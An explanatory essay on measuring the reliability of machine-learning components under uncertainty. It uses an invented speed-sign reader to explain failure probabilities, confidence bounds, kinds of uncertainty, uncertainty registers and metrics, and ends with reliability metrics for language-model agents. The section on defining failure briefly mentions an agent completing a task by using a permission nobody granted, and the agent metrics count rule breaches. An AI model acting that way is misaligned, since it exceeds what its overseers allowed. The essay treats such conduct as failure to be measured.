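# Measuring and monitoring the reliability of a machine-learning component whose uncertainty cannot be fully determined

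## What it means to measure the reliability of a learned component

A learned component is a part of a larger system, and its behaviour comes from fitting to data instead of from rules a programmer wrote. Examples include a camera module that recognises traffic signs, a classifier that flags tumours in scans, and a language model that plans tasks and calls software tools. Developers usually measure such a component by its accuracy, which is the share of test inputs with known correct answers that it gets right. Accuracy is easy to obtain and compare, but it does not measure reliability.

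In engineering, reliability means performing a stated function under stated conditions for a stated period. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, apply this definition to AI and also require clear evidence. They argue that average benchmark accuracy measures only a system's capability. Suppose two sign readers each get 99% of signs right, but one makes all its mistakes by reading speed limits too low and the other by reading them too high. The first kind of mistake irritates the drivers behind, while the second can make a car speed past a school. An average is also of little use to an individual user. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, point out that a patient wants to know how far to trust her own test result, not how well the test performs across everyone who takes it.

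An average failure rate can hide large differences between kinds of request. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which three language models extracted the hazard statements that the European Chemicals Agency lists for a substance, with ten runs per model on each of nine substances. No model failed on substances with a single hazard statement. On those with two or more, GPT-5-mini failed in 0 of 70 runs, Gemini-2.5-Flash in 7 of 69 and Qwen2.5-VL-3B in 30 of 70. A firm could therefore expect Qwen to fail on about 9% of requests if one in five involved a substance with two or more statements, and on about 34% if four in five did, which is the mix assumed in the paper. These percentages are rough, because the experiment covered only nine substances and ten runs on one substance are not ten independent tests. But the fourfold gap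 between them comes entirely from the mix of requests, which depends on who is using the model and for what.

### What a reliability claim has to contain

Pan and colleagues accept a reliability claim only if it comes with a failure definition, an operating envelope and documented evidence. The failure definition covers wrong outcomes and unacceptable ways of reaching right ones, such as an agent finishing its task by using a permission nobody gave it. The envelope describes the intended users, the inputs, the tools around the component and the changes in conditions the developers expect. The evidence combines tests before release with monitoring afterwards, and it holds only while those conditions stay materially the same.

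Self-driving cars on trial in California illustrate the scheme. The function is autonomous driving on public roads, and the envelope is the state's public roads between December 2017 and November 2019. A failure is a disengagement, meaning any exit from autonomous mode. The evidence is the disengagement reports that testing companies must file, together with their mileage. Waymo recorded 224 disengagements and Zoox 58, but Waymo's rate was lower, at 0.083 per 1,000 miles compared with 0.593 for Zoox. The rate also depends on the dates chosen, since that of a third company, Cruise, fell by about 7% a month over the period. The failure definition is the weakest part of this measurement, because a disengagement is not a crash and the count leaves out hazardous driving when nobody takes over.

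### An invented sign reader, and the vocabulary

In an invented example, a learned component in a car reads speed-limit signs. Reading a limit higher than the posted one is a dangerous failure, meaning a wrong output that can lead to harm in the system that uses it. The target is fewer than 1 dangerous failure in 1,000 signs, at 99% confidence. The developers tested the component on 5,000 signs, 250 of them in heavy rain, and saw no dangerous failures.

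Each sign the car passes is a *demand*, one occasion on which the system asks the component for an output. The *probability of failure on demand* is the chance that a demand drawn from real operation ends in a failure of the stated kind; at a value of 0.001 the car would misread one sign in 1,000 dangerously, in the long run. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, adapt this older measure to classifiers as the probability of misclassification per random input. That measure counts every misclassification, although they note that only some bear on safety: a red traffic light labelled green does, while a green one labelled red only hurts performance. For the sign reader, only readings above the posted limit count. Their definition is an integral over all possible inputs. Once an assessor has sorted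 the inputs into K kinds, it becomes a weighted sum:

probability of failure on demand = p₁θ₁ + p₂θ₂ + … + p_Kθ_K

Here θ₁ is the probability of failure on a demand of the first kind and p₁ is the share of real demands of that kind, and likewise for the other kinds. Together, the shares form the *operational profile*. A car in Bergen passes more signs in heavy rain than a car in Seville, so the same component can have different failure probabilities in the two cities. In the invented test, 5% of the signs were seen in rain, and whether that is the right share depends on where the cars will drive.

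The *operating domain* (standards call it the operational design domain) is the set of conditions in which the makers intend the component to be used. For the sign reader, it might be public roads in one country, by day and night, in rain but not snow. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data used to train or test the component and the data it receives in use. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Shafaei, Kugele and Osman, 2018) gives the example of a driving system trained and tested in a country with orderly traffic, then used in one with chaotic traffic.

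Many components attach a confidence score to each output, and *calibration* is how closely those scores match the observed frequency of correct outputs. A well-calibrated sign reader is right about nine in ten of the signs it reports with 90% confidence. A single confident mistake is little evidence for or against calibration. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reproduce a case where an image classifier answered "stone wall" with 87.63% confidence and was wrong, but even a perfectly calibrated classifier would be wrong about one time in eight at that score.

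A component with a small failure probability could easily read 5,000 test signs without a failure, so a test with no failures does not show that the probability is zero. Assessors therefore report an *upper confidence bound*, which they compute from the test data. If the test were repeated many times, the bound would be at or above the true failure probability in a stated share of the repetitions. The sign reader meets its target if its 99% bound is below 0.001. The calculation assumes that the test signs resemble a random draw from real driving. Taken alone, the 250 signs in heavy rain support a much weaker bound than all 5,000 do.

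### Chance and ignorance

A prediction can be uncertain because the task itself involves chance (*aleatoric* uncertainty) or because somebody lacks knowledge (*epistemic* uncertainty). In Hüllermeier and Waegeman's example, someone who knows no Swahili may be as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail as whether a coin will land heads or tails. They can look up the word in a dictionary, but they have no way to settle the coin toss in advance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman also borrow the example of a weather forecaster, who can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or can put it at 20% on so little data that the estimate is itself unreliable.

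Mud that makes a 30 look exactly like an 80 causes aleatoric uncertainty for the sign reader, while a shortage of rainy pictures in the training data causes epistemic uncertainty. More training pictures may reduce the uncertainty from rain but will not reduce the uncertainty from mud.

The textbook border between chance and ignorance moves when the set-up changes. Hüllermeier and Waegeman themselves show two classes of data that overlap when the learner sees one feature and separate cleanly when it sees a second. If the car has a digital map of speed limits, its uncertainty about the muddy sign is no longer a matter of chance. Even the coin is open to dispute, since a person who knew its full physical state could predict the toss better than chance (*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, 2025). *The frame problem in quantitative practice*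 (2026) treats the border as the analyst's decision about where to stop refining. It also describes a further kind of uncertainty, about whether the analyst's categories fit the situation at all, and counts it among the kinds that are hard to quantify.

Researchers also disagree on how to define epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, describe a learner that has narrowed the possible models for a yes-or-no question to two, one certain of yes and the other certain of no. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement among the remaining models, but close to its minimum if it means how many models remain. Measurements have not yet separated the two kinds of uncertainty either. *Position* cites experiments in which estimates of the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so in practice both gave much the same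 information. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, still report no universally accepted definition.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) shows why test planners can't count on more of the same data to reduce uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge. In its example, all the training data come from region A of the input space, where the answers are coin flips. In region B, a hidden switch fixes the answer, and nothing in region A depends on the switch. A million more examples from A would leave the uncertainty about B unchanged, while one example from B would remove it. The paper therefore splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that shrinks with more data from the same source and a part that shrinks only with data from somewhere else. The example is deliberately extreme,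 and pictures of dry road signs surely carry some information about wet ones. Still, a developer who responds to every doubt about heavy rain by driving more miles in the sun is making a milder form of the mistake of collecting more data from A to learn about B.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) starts from the decision to be made and defines uncertainty as the loss one should expect from the best available action, given current beliefs. Suppose the loss is 100 units for driving by an 80 limit where the sign reads 50, and 1 unit for driving by a 50 limit where it reads 80. If the sign reader gives 90% to "50" and 10% to "80", keeping to 50 has an expected loss of 0.1. With the percentages swapped, keeping to 50 is still the better choice, with an expected loss of 0.9 against 10 for driving by the 80 limit. Entropy, a standard measure of how spread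 out a set of probabilities is, has the same value in both cases. These losses are invented, and the main practical objection to the approach is that real ones are hard to agree on. But it directs an assessor first to the useful questions of how much harm an error would do and what new information would make it less likely.

### Why ordinary software practice does not carry over

Testers check conventional software against a specification. Learned components are used largely because nobody can write a full specification for some tasks, such as recognising a speed-limit sign through a wet windscreen. Shafaei and colleagues note that the functional requirements are implicit in the training data, which are by definition incomplete. Rare and dangerous situations are the most likely to be missing. In their example, a country's traffic rules allow overtaking on one side only, but a network trained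 on examples of driving there is not guaranteed to have learned the rule.

Testers of ordinary programs also save effort by trying one input from a group that the program should treat alike. This shortcut is risky with a learned component, whose output can change abruptly between inputs that look the same to a person. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show a scathing film review that a text classifier correctly labels as negative, but changing "this" to "that" in the first sentence flips the label to positive. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, point to image classifiers that fail after a change to a single pixel. Even a perfectly stable classifier can be quite unreliable. Dong and colleagues give the example of one that answers "dog" to every input.

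Repairing a learned component also differs from repairing conventional software. A programmer who fixes one function can often show that the rest of the program does not depend on it. Retraining adjusts many parameters together, and each contributes to many outputs, so a new version of the sign reader may handle rain better but misread signs that the old version got right. The results of the 5,000-sign test therefore apply only to the version tested. Pan and colleagues want developers to document any change to the model or to the prompts, tools or workflow around it, and to retest whatever the change affects. After a full retraining, it is hard to justify retesting less than the whole component.

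Researchers disagree about how much of established safety and reliability engineering applies to learned components. Rueß and Burton argue that safety standards such as ISO 26262 for cars and DO-178C for aircraft software do not readily apply, because they presuppose complete specifications, predictable behaviour and well-defined operating conditions. Pan and colleagues find the principles of reliability engineering still usable once terms such as "repair" and "stress" are redefined. The two positions are closer than they sound, because a component that cannot be checked against a written specification can still be tested by counting its failures on a representative sample of demands. This requires only a way to recognise a failure and a defensible sample, though the sample is harder to get.

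### The order of the work

An assessor of the sign reader first separates the uncertainties that can be given a defensible number from those that cannot, then defines which misreadings count as failures and chooses metrics that capture them. The test results then give an upper bound on the failure rate. That bound describes the component as a whole, so the assessor also needs an uncertainty estimate for each reading and a check on whether those estimates can be trusted. Once the cars are on the road, the next tasks are to detect unfamiliar inputs and likely errors as they occur, and to track the error rate even though there will rarely be anyone to confirm what the sign showed. Some failures will be of a kind nobody thought of, so the car needs limits on what a wrong reading can do and a fallback, which is something it does instead of using the component's output. The last step is to decide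 whether all this evidence is enough to put the component into service, and how long that decision remains valid.

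## Sorting the uncertainties into those that can be measured and those that cannot

A manager who asks how uncertain the engineers are about the sign reader would probably like a single percentage, but several numbers fit that description and measure different things. One is the expected loss from the best action, given the component's own probabilities. Another is the error rate on a test set, and a third is how much the correct answers vary. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) point out in *Subjective Risk Decomposition* that *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* distinguishes these three. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* also allows that the reference data behind the last two may be imperfect.

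A larger obstacle is that each number depends on an assumption that may be wrong. A test on 5,000 signs helps estimate the failure rate if those signs resemble the ones cars meet in real driving. The engineers might put a number on their confidence in that resemblance, but this second number depends on their knowledge of where the cars will go, which can also be questioned. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, borrow the name "uncertainty escalator" for this regress. Some researchers have tried to combine the confidence in every piece of evidence into one score, using networks of conditional probabilities or Dempster–Shafer theory, which lets part of a belief stay uncommitted. Rueß and Burton warn that such methods can give implausible results.

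### From risk to ignorance

Burton and Herd start from a distinction the economist Frank Knight made in 1921 between decisions under certainty, risk and uncertainty. Under certainty, the decision-maker knows what every option will lead to. Under risk, she knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Under uncertainty in Knight's sense, she knows the possible outcomes but has no probabilities for them. According to Burton and Herd, safety work aims for decisions under risk wherever certainty is unattainable.

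According to the economist Sheila Dow, whom Burton and Herd follow here, a probability is measurable only if someone knows the full range of outcomes and the structure that generates them. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on uncertainty in neural networks, uses roulette as an example of known odds but gives each outcome a frequency of 1/36. A European wheel has 37 pockets and an American one 38, because of the zeros. The error is trivial, but a gambler who assumed 36 outcomes would treat zero as impossible.

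Dow arranges uncertainty in levels, and Burton and Herd use the first four. The examples in the last column are for the hypothetical sign reader.

| Level | What is in doubt | How an assessor can express it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The outcome of a process that varies by nature | Variance | Glare differs from sign to sign |
| 2 | A value inferred from limited evidence | Degree of belief or confidence interval | 5,000 signs do not fix the failure rate exactly |
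| 3 | Whether the evidence is complete and relevant | Subjective probability or evidence theory, at best | The test routes may differ from customers' routes |
| 4 | The assumed structure of the situation | A ranking, at best | The list of conditions that matter may have gaps |

Bradley and Drechsler use a separate scale to grade how hard the judgement is at any of these levels. Certainty means full knowledge. *Mild* uncertainty leaves enough information for a precise judgement, such as a probability, and *severe* uncertainty leaves only enough for a partial or imprecise one. Ignorance allows no judgement. Doubt about the test routes might be mild if the developers have driving logs from customers' cars, and severe if they have only a sales forecast.

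Burton and Herd hold that reliable quantitative statements cannot be made at level 4. People usually call severe uncertainty or ignorance at this level unknown unknowns, and only somebody with knowledge from outside the system can resolve it. Numbers are already less reliable at level 3, because a probability there expresses somebody's opinion of how complete the evidence is. Burton and Herd therefore reserve high confidence for arguments in which uncertainty is no worse than mild at all four levels. Testing more signs on the same routes narrows the interval at level 2 but does not reduce the uncertainty at levels 3 and 4. Their article is theoretical, and they do not test whether two assessors would assign the same doubt to the same level.

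### Specification, surroundings, sensors and labels

An incomplete specification is the hardest source of uncertainty to quantify. Lorries in France carry round stickers on the back showing their own speed limits. If the requirements do not mention these stickers, no test can show how often the sign reader gets them wrong, since nobody has decided what a wrong reading would be. Burton and Herd describe the same difficulty with a pedestrian detector. Engineers can define "pedestrian" only in words, which leaves severe uncertainty (level 4) and possibly ignorance. One remedy Burton and Herd give is to require the detector to find every obstacle, human or not.

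Burton (2023), in seminar slides also titled *Addressing Uncertainty in the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning*, warns of a "specification paradox", in which developers use machine learning because they lack a specification but still need one to say when the result is safe. Test data from the same source as the training data help little, because both tend to lack the same cases. Nobody can estimate or bound all of this uncertainty, but having several people label the same signs independently can at least show how often the written requirements leave room for disagreement.

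In an open environment, developers can measure only some of the uncertainty. Driving logs give an estimate of how often rain or dusk occurs, but no list covers every combination of conditions. Rueß and Burton cite a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode that required a white truck, a brightly lit sky, and a particular height and angle of the truck, none of which is remarkable alone. More driving is a slow way to find such combinations. In a variant of Young's two-region example, a small share of the data comes from the region that matters, but a data set of n examples removes almost none of the uncertainty about that region unless the share is at least about 1/n. If a condition affects 1 sign in 100,000, a random sample of 5,000 signs contains on average 0.05 examples of it. Developers can sometimes use the rate at which new conditions turn up to bound how often unlisted ones occur, but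 they have neither an estimate nor a useful bound for the component's behaviour in those conditions.

Uncertainty from imperfect sensors is easier to measure, because engineers can photograph the same sign many times or wet the lens on purpose. In *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, Kläs and Jöckel describe a traffic-sign network that reports a speed limit of 50 with, for example, 99.99% confidence. They add software that also uses a rain sensor and the car's position to estimate the chance of error, which it puts below 0.2% in dry weather and below 1.7% with 7 mm of rain an hour. If the car is in New York, outside the intended area, the software gives only "below 100%", which is not a useful limit.

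Wrong labels matter more as the target gets stricter. Suppose people mislabelled 1 test sign in 500. The 5,000 signs would then include about ten wrong labels, and most would show up as disagreements with the component. It is more worrying if the labeller and the component both read a blurred 30 as 80, because the test counts that as a correct answer. Relabelling a sample of the pictures gives an estimate of ordinary slips. Detecting shared mistakes requires an independent record, such as the road authority's register of signs, since a second labeller may misread the same blurred sign.

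### The fitted model

A test directly estimates how often the fitted model fails in known conditions and gives an upper bound on that failure rate at a stated confidence level. Many developers also have the model estimate how much of its uncertainty comes from chance and how much from lack of knowledge.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, argue that current methods cannot make this division properly. They trace ignorance about the right answer to five causes:

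- the family of models may be too simple for the task;
- the training method may pull the model systematically away from the best member of that family;
- a different sample of training data would have given a different model;
- so would different random choices during training, such as the starting weights;
- the data in use may differ from the training data.

The usual methods leave out the first two causes, which together produce bias. No single method examined captures the effects of both the sample and the random choices.

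Bias also gets counted as noise. A model that predicts both a value and its noise level estimates the noise from its own errors. If the true noise has a variance of 1 and the prediction is consistently off by 2, the model will learn a variance of about 1 + 2² = 5. Jiménez and colleagues demonstrate this with a deep ensemble, a set of neural networks trained separately on the same task. In one region of their artificial data, the curve wiggled sharply and had almost no noise. The networks smoothed over the wiggles and greatly overestimated the noise, but they largely agreed with one another, so the estimate of ignorance stayed low. A developer who trusted those figures would attribute the errors in that region to chance, when a better model would have reduced them.

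Young reaches a similar conclusion by proof. In the training regimes he analyses, disagreement within an ensemble reflects the training procedure and can shrink to zero while real ignorance remains. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) notes that when models divide pictures into labelled regions, the uncertainty measure that works best for a task is not always the one theory recommends.

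Wizgall and colleagues built a benchmark where the true uncertainties are known by keeping the inputs of 13 real data sets and generating the answers from known families of functions with known noise. Across 17 methods, the rank correlation between estimated and true uncertainty ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for chance and from 0.16 to 0.69 for ignorance. The two true uncertainties were themselves correlated at 0.42, if ignorance means the spread of the functions that remain plausible given the data. Some of the overlap that earlier experiments found between the two estimates may therefore be real, and Wizgall and colleagues judge the excess less severe than earlier work had suggested. All their tasks involved predicting a number, so the figures may not apply to reading signs.

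*JUCAL* (2026) takes a milder view of the dispute and keeps the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. It defines aleatoric uncertainty as what would remain for someone who knew the true distribution of answers for each input. The definition is clear, but nobody knows that distribution for a real road sign. An assessor can reasonably use estimates of the two uncertainties to choose which pictures to inspect first, but neither estimate is good enough to serve as a measured quantity in a safety claim.

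### Changes after release

Developers can remove the uncertainty from software updates by freezing the version. They have less control over a new design of road sign, an ageing camera or a customer who takes the car abroad. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* gives the example of a clinical model that performs well on patients like those in its training data, then degrades because the hospital's catchment area or diagnostic practice has changed. Calibration checks on the original patients could not have revealed this in advance.

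Before release, there are no data to estimate such effects. A fixed review date or a restricted sales area limits how much change the component can encounter, but not the effects of that change. Once the cars are on the road, monitoring can provide an estimate after a delay.

With language-model agents, how an uncertainty is sorted can change during a single conversation. Kirchhof and colleagues point out that an ambiguous request looks like irreducible uncertainty until the agent asks a clarifying question. Uncertainty can also seem reducible until the agent looks something up and the ambiguity remains.

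### Adding the unknown to the known

An assessor who accepts that the list of conditions has gaps can still work out how much the gaps could matter. Call a condition known if it is on the list and the test covered it, and unknown otherwise. Every demand falls under one heading or the other, so the weighted sum for the probability of failure on demand has just two terms:

P(failure) = P(failure | known) × P(known) + P(failure | unknown) × P(unknown)

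where P(failure | known) is the probability of a dangerous failure on a demand in known conditions. No probability is greater than 1. Replacing P(known) and P(failure | unknown) with 1 can therefore only raise the right-hand side, which leaves

P(failure) ≤ P(failure | known) + P(unknown)

Suppose the invented sign reader meets unforeseen conditions on 1 sign in 1,000, and nobody knows anything about its errors in those conditions. The second term is then 0.001, which is as large as the target itself. The developers could not show that the component meets the target even if it never failed in known conditions.

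In the actual test, the component read 5,000 signs without a dangerous failure, so the standard calculation puts the first term at no more than about 0.00092 with 99% confidence. That leaves much less for the second term, which covers everything nobody thought of: 0.00008, or about 1 sign in 12,500. Testing another 50,000 signs in familiar conditions without a dangerous failure would reduce the first term but not the second.

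The inequality is pessimistic because it assumes that every unforeseen condition causes a dangerous failure. If a sign were covered in snow, a sign reader might well report nothing, or a limit that is too low. If an independent check stopped nine in ten of the readings that were too high in unforeseen conditions, the second term would fall from 0.001 to 0.0001. But the engineers would need a reason to expect the check to work in conditions they did not foresee, for instance that it uses a map rather than the camera.

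### The Bayesian objection

Bayesians hold that every uncertainty can be given a probability. *It's all in your head* (2026) states the general position that a probability expresses a person's rational degree of belief, whether the uncertainty comes from ignorance or from chance. Suppose someone knows only that a computer program prints 1 with a certain chance, and has no reason to treat one run differently from another. Her degree of belief that the next run will print 1 should equal that chance. On this view, Knight's distinction marks a difference in how much people know, and probability applies to both sides of it.

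The objection has practical force because whoever releases the cars is already assuming that unforeseen conditions are unlikely to cause too many dangerous failures. Stating that probability openly seems better than leaving it implicit.

One reply is that the verdict may depend entirely on the stated odds. Suppose the sign reader's failure probability is 0.0005 in known conditions, and it meets unknown conditions on 1 sign in 1,000. An engineer who believes that a tenth of those encounters would end in a dangerous failure gets a total of about 0.0006, which meets the target. Her colleague believes nine-tenths would, gets about 0.0014 and rejects the component. The 5,000 test signs provide no evidence about which of them is right. They could report the result for a range of prior beliefs, which is good practice, but *The frame problem in quantitative practice* points out that this explores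 only the possibilities the analyst has written down.

Nobody can check the calibration of beliefs about a kind of event that has never happened. Anyone can check a weather forecaster's 90% forecasts of rain by counting how often it rained, but without such a record the analyst has to choose a class of supposedly similar events for comparison. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* retells the story of a turkey whose confidence in being fed grows every morning and is highest just before it is killed for the holiday.

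A Bayesian should reserve some probability for "something not on the list", which is the P(unknown) in the inequality. But she can't infer how the sign reader will behave in conditions she hasn't identified, so she has to supply P(failure | unknown) from her own opinion. Such subjective probabilities are useful for deciding what to test next or choosing between two designs, but they are weak evidence that a component fails on fewer than 1 sign in 1,000.

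Imprecise probabilities are a middle position, in which the assessor states a range or a set of probabilities and makes it as wide as the evidence requires. This suits severe uncertainty in Bradley and Drechsler's sense, where the assessor can make a partial judgement but not a precise one. In the example of the two engineers, letting P(failure | unknown) run from 0 to 1 gives a total between about 0.0005 and 0.0015. The target lies inside that range, so the engineers cannot tell whether it is met. If they can defend a limit of 0.1 for unknown conditions, the upper end drops to 0.0006 and the target is met. The assessor still has to choose the ends of the range, and a wide range is often inconclusive. That is tolerable for a safety target, because the engineers can see which gap in the evidence to work on.

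### A register of uncertainties

A written register lets an assessor record all this without combining it into one total. Burton and Herd's table for a pedestrian detector lists each claim, the doubt about it, how severe the doubt is and what might reduce it. The register below adds the assumption behind each entry and the evidence that would reveal a breach. The entries are for the invented sign reader, and readers can replace them with their own. An entry can be "None", which is more useful than a number nobody can defend.

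| Source | Estimate or bound | Assumption it rests on | How a breach would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete specification | None; the rate of disagreement among labellers is a partial clue | The requirements cover every sign the camera will meet | Drivers or labellers report signs with no agreed reading |
| Mix of known conditions | Estimate from driving logs | Customers drive where the logged cars drove | The share of signs seen in rain or at night differs from the logs |
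| Frequency of unknown conditions | Bound from how often new conditions still turn up | Future driving resembles recent driving, and reviewers recognise a new condition | New conditions turn up more often than the bound allows |
| Behaviour in unknown conditions | None; count every such demand as a dangerous failure | None | Not applicable |
| Sensors | Estimate from repeated pictures of the same signs | Cameras in customers' cars are in the same state as the test cameras | Readings of one sign vary more between cars than they did in the test |
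| Labels | Estimate from relabelling a sample | A second labeller does not repeat the first one's mistakes | Labels conflict with the road authority's register |
| Fitted model in known conditions | At most about 0.00092 dangerous failures per sign, at 99% confidence | The test signs resemble a random draw from real driving in those conditions | Reviewed drives contain more dangerous misreadings than the bound allows |
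| Changes after release | None before release; a review date limits exposure | The software stays frozen and the cars stay in the intended country | A new sign design appears, or a car reports a different version or a position abroad |

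## Defining failure and choosing performance metrics

A bound of 0.00092 dangerous failures per sign means little until someone has defined which readings are dangerous. That depends on the car that uses the sign reader, so an assessor has to start from the harm and work back to the component. Dong and colleagues also consider it unwise to study safety apart from the system and its application.

### From harm to a failure definition

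The harm in the invented example is a crash at excess speed. A misread sign contributes to one only if the sign reader reports too high a limit, the car adopts it, and neither the driver nor another system corrects it in time. Only readings above the posted limit are therefore dangerous, provided the car slows down gently. If it braked hard at every lower limit, reading 120 as 30 on a motorway could cause a rear-end crash, and the definition of failure would also have to include readings that are too low.

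The same chain links the component's target error rate to the rate of harm. Suppose the car passes 40 signs an hour. If the component dangerously misreads 1 sign in 1,000, it does so once every 25 hours of driving. If the makers can accept only one uncorrected misreading in 1,000 hours, the driver and the car's other systems must catch all but 1 in 40. The signs that the component misreads may be the dirty or half-hidden ones that drivers misread too. If nobody can defend the assumption that enough of these errors will be caught, the component needs a stricter target.

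Missing a sign can also be dangerous. If a car keeps to the old limit until it reads a new one, missing a 50 sign after a stretch of 80 has the same effect as misreading the sign as 80. The example's definition covers only wrong readings, so the developers need to count missed signs separately.

Pan and colleagues argue that a generative system behaves reliably when it detects that its reasoning is incomplete and abstains or asks a person. That seems right when a person is available to take over. But if abstentions don't count as failures, a sign reader that abstained on every sign would have a perfect record, so any failure rate calculated this way should come with the share of demands the component answered.

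For language-model systems, Pan and colleagues also count a correct answer reached through invalid reasoning as a failure. This is harder to apply, since the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Failure is easier to define in their example of a maintenance assistant, which retrieves an outdated procedure that the language model presents as current and a technician then follows. No part seems to have failed on its own, but the developers could catch the problem by defining any use of a withdrawn procedure as a failure, even if the model summarised it perfectly. Pan and colleagues suggest looking for such failures at four levels: the technical components, the loop in which an agent plans and acts, how the agent handles the limits on its authority, and the network of agents and people around it.

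### What different metrics leave out

Suppose the invented sign reader got 100 of its 5,000 test signs wrong, always by reading the limit too low. A second reader got only 50 wrong, but read two of those too high. The second reader is more accurate, at 99% compared with 98%.

Weighting the errors by severity reverses the order. With the losses used earlier, 100 units for a reading that is too high and 1 for one that is too low, the sign reader's errors total 100 units and the rival's total 248. The developers don't have to agree on the exact weight of a dangerous error. The rival's total is 48 plus twice that weight, while the sign reader's stays at 100, so the sign reader is better whenever the weight is above 26. A weighted total is useful for choosing between designs but less suitable for deciding whether a design is safe, because a large enough reduction in harmless errors can offset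 an extra dangerous one.

Counting dangerous failures per demand prevents such trades. The sign reader had none and the rival had 2 in 5,000. This count is the natural measure for a safety target, though it treats a 50 read as 60 the same as a 50 read as 120. It also ignores nuisance errors, which may lead drivers to switch the system off. A rate per hour lets an assessor add the component's failures to those of brakes and tyres, but it changes with the route. In a city with 100 signs an hour, the same component would fail two and a half times as often per hour as in the earlier calculation.

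An average over all signs is a poor measure of accuracy in rain. If 20 of the sign reader's 100 errors occurred among the 250 signs in heavy rain, it read 92% of those signs correctly and 98.3% of the others. Reporting the worst result across a list of conditions would show this difference and help developers decide where to restrict use or collect more data. But this metric covers only the listed conditions, and the worst of many small samples tends to look bad by chance. If a component has a true error rate of 2% in each of 20 conditions and is tested on 50 signs per condition, there is about an 80% chance that at least one condition will show an error rate of 6% or more.

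Stability is the share of outputs that stay the same when testers alter the input slightly, for instance by dimming a picture. It shows how far a test result applies to similar inputs, but a stable component can still be wrong. Dong and colleagues therefore use a conceptual equation in which reliability is generalisability (how well the model does on new inputs drawn from the operational profile) times robustness (how well it does on inputs close to them). Their method weights instability around an input by how often such inputs occur in use.

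| Metric | What it can hide | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | Which errors do harm, and where they occur | An early comparison of models on the same task |
| Errors weighted by severity | Rare grave errors behind many avoided small ones | A choice between designs, if the order survives a change of weights |
| Dangerous failures per demand | Nuisance errors and degrees of danger | Whether the component meets its safety target |
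| Dangerous failures per hour | The number of demands in an hour | How much of the whole system's risk comes from the component |
| Worst result over named conditions | Conditions not on the list, and chance in small samples | Where to restrict use or test more |
| Stability under small changes | Errors that stay the same | Whether to trust results on inputs close to the tested ones |

### Evidence that one property does not stand in for another

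Measuring several properties would be wasteful if a component that did well on one usually did well on the rest. Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, tested this on 234 existing image classifiers and 287 they trained themselves. The classifiers identified animals in camera-trap pictures, land use in satellite images, or breast cancer in slides of lymph nodes. Each model received five scores between 0 and 1:

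- accuracy on new data from the same source as the training data;
- robustness to distribution shift, meaning accuracy on shifted data divided by ordinary accuracy;
- adversarial robustness, the same ratio for pictures altered slightly on purpose to cause errors;
- calibration;
- detection of inputs from outside the training distribution.

The scores were largely unrelated. For most pairs, the R² (the share of variation in one score explained by a linear relation to the other) was below 0.2. One exception was that models robust to distribution shift also tended to be better calibrated on all three tasks. Corso and colleagues subtracted the average of each group of training methods before comparing scores, so the finding is about differences between models trained in similar ways. It applies to a developer choosing between several candidates, who can't assume that a model that scores well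 on the measured properties will also do well on the unmeasured ones.

Even methods aimed at a particular property did not always improve it. For example, training methods meant to make models work equally well across known subgroups of data, such as pictures from different cameras, did not consistently improve robustness to shift. Combining several models improved every score except the detection of unfamiliar inputs.

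Corso and colleagues also average the five scores into one, with equal weights in their experiments, and warn that this loses detail. They set no thresholds, so the average can't be used to judge whether a model is good enough. They note that aviation can require failure rates as low as one in a billion per hour, while much higher rates are sometimes acceptable in medicine when the alternative is also risky.

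It is harder to defend their choice to score robustness to shift by averaging the results on three shifted data sets instead of taking the worst. They average because they want the best-scoring models to do well on all three, but using the worst result would serve that aim better. A model that keeps 95%, 95% and 50% of its accuracy averages 80%, the same as one that keeps 80% on all three.

### Twelve metrics for language-model agents

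Testing an agent that books flights or edits files raises questions that scoring a single labelled picture does not, such as whether the agent would do the same thing tomorrow. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) divides reliability into four dimensions that recur in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields, and measures them with twelve metrics. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

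| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs of a task that succeed |
| | Kinds of action | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often each kind of action occurs |
| | Order of actions | 1 minus the average number of edits needed to turn one run's sequence of actions into another's, as a share of the longer sequence |
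| | Resources | A score that falls as cost, time and number of calls vary more between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with simulated tool failures divided by normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| | Environment | The same ratio with changed data formats and renamed fields |
| | Prompt | The same ratio with reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and success rate |
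| | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the worst breach, over tasks with a breach |

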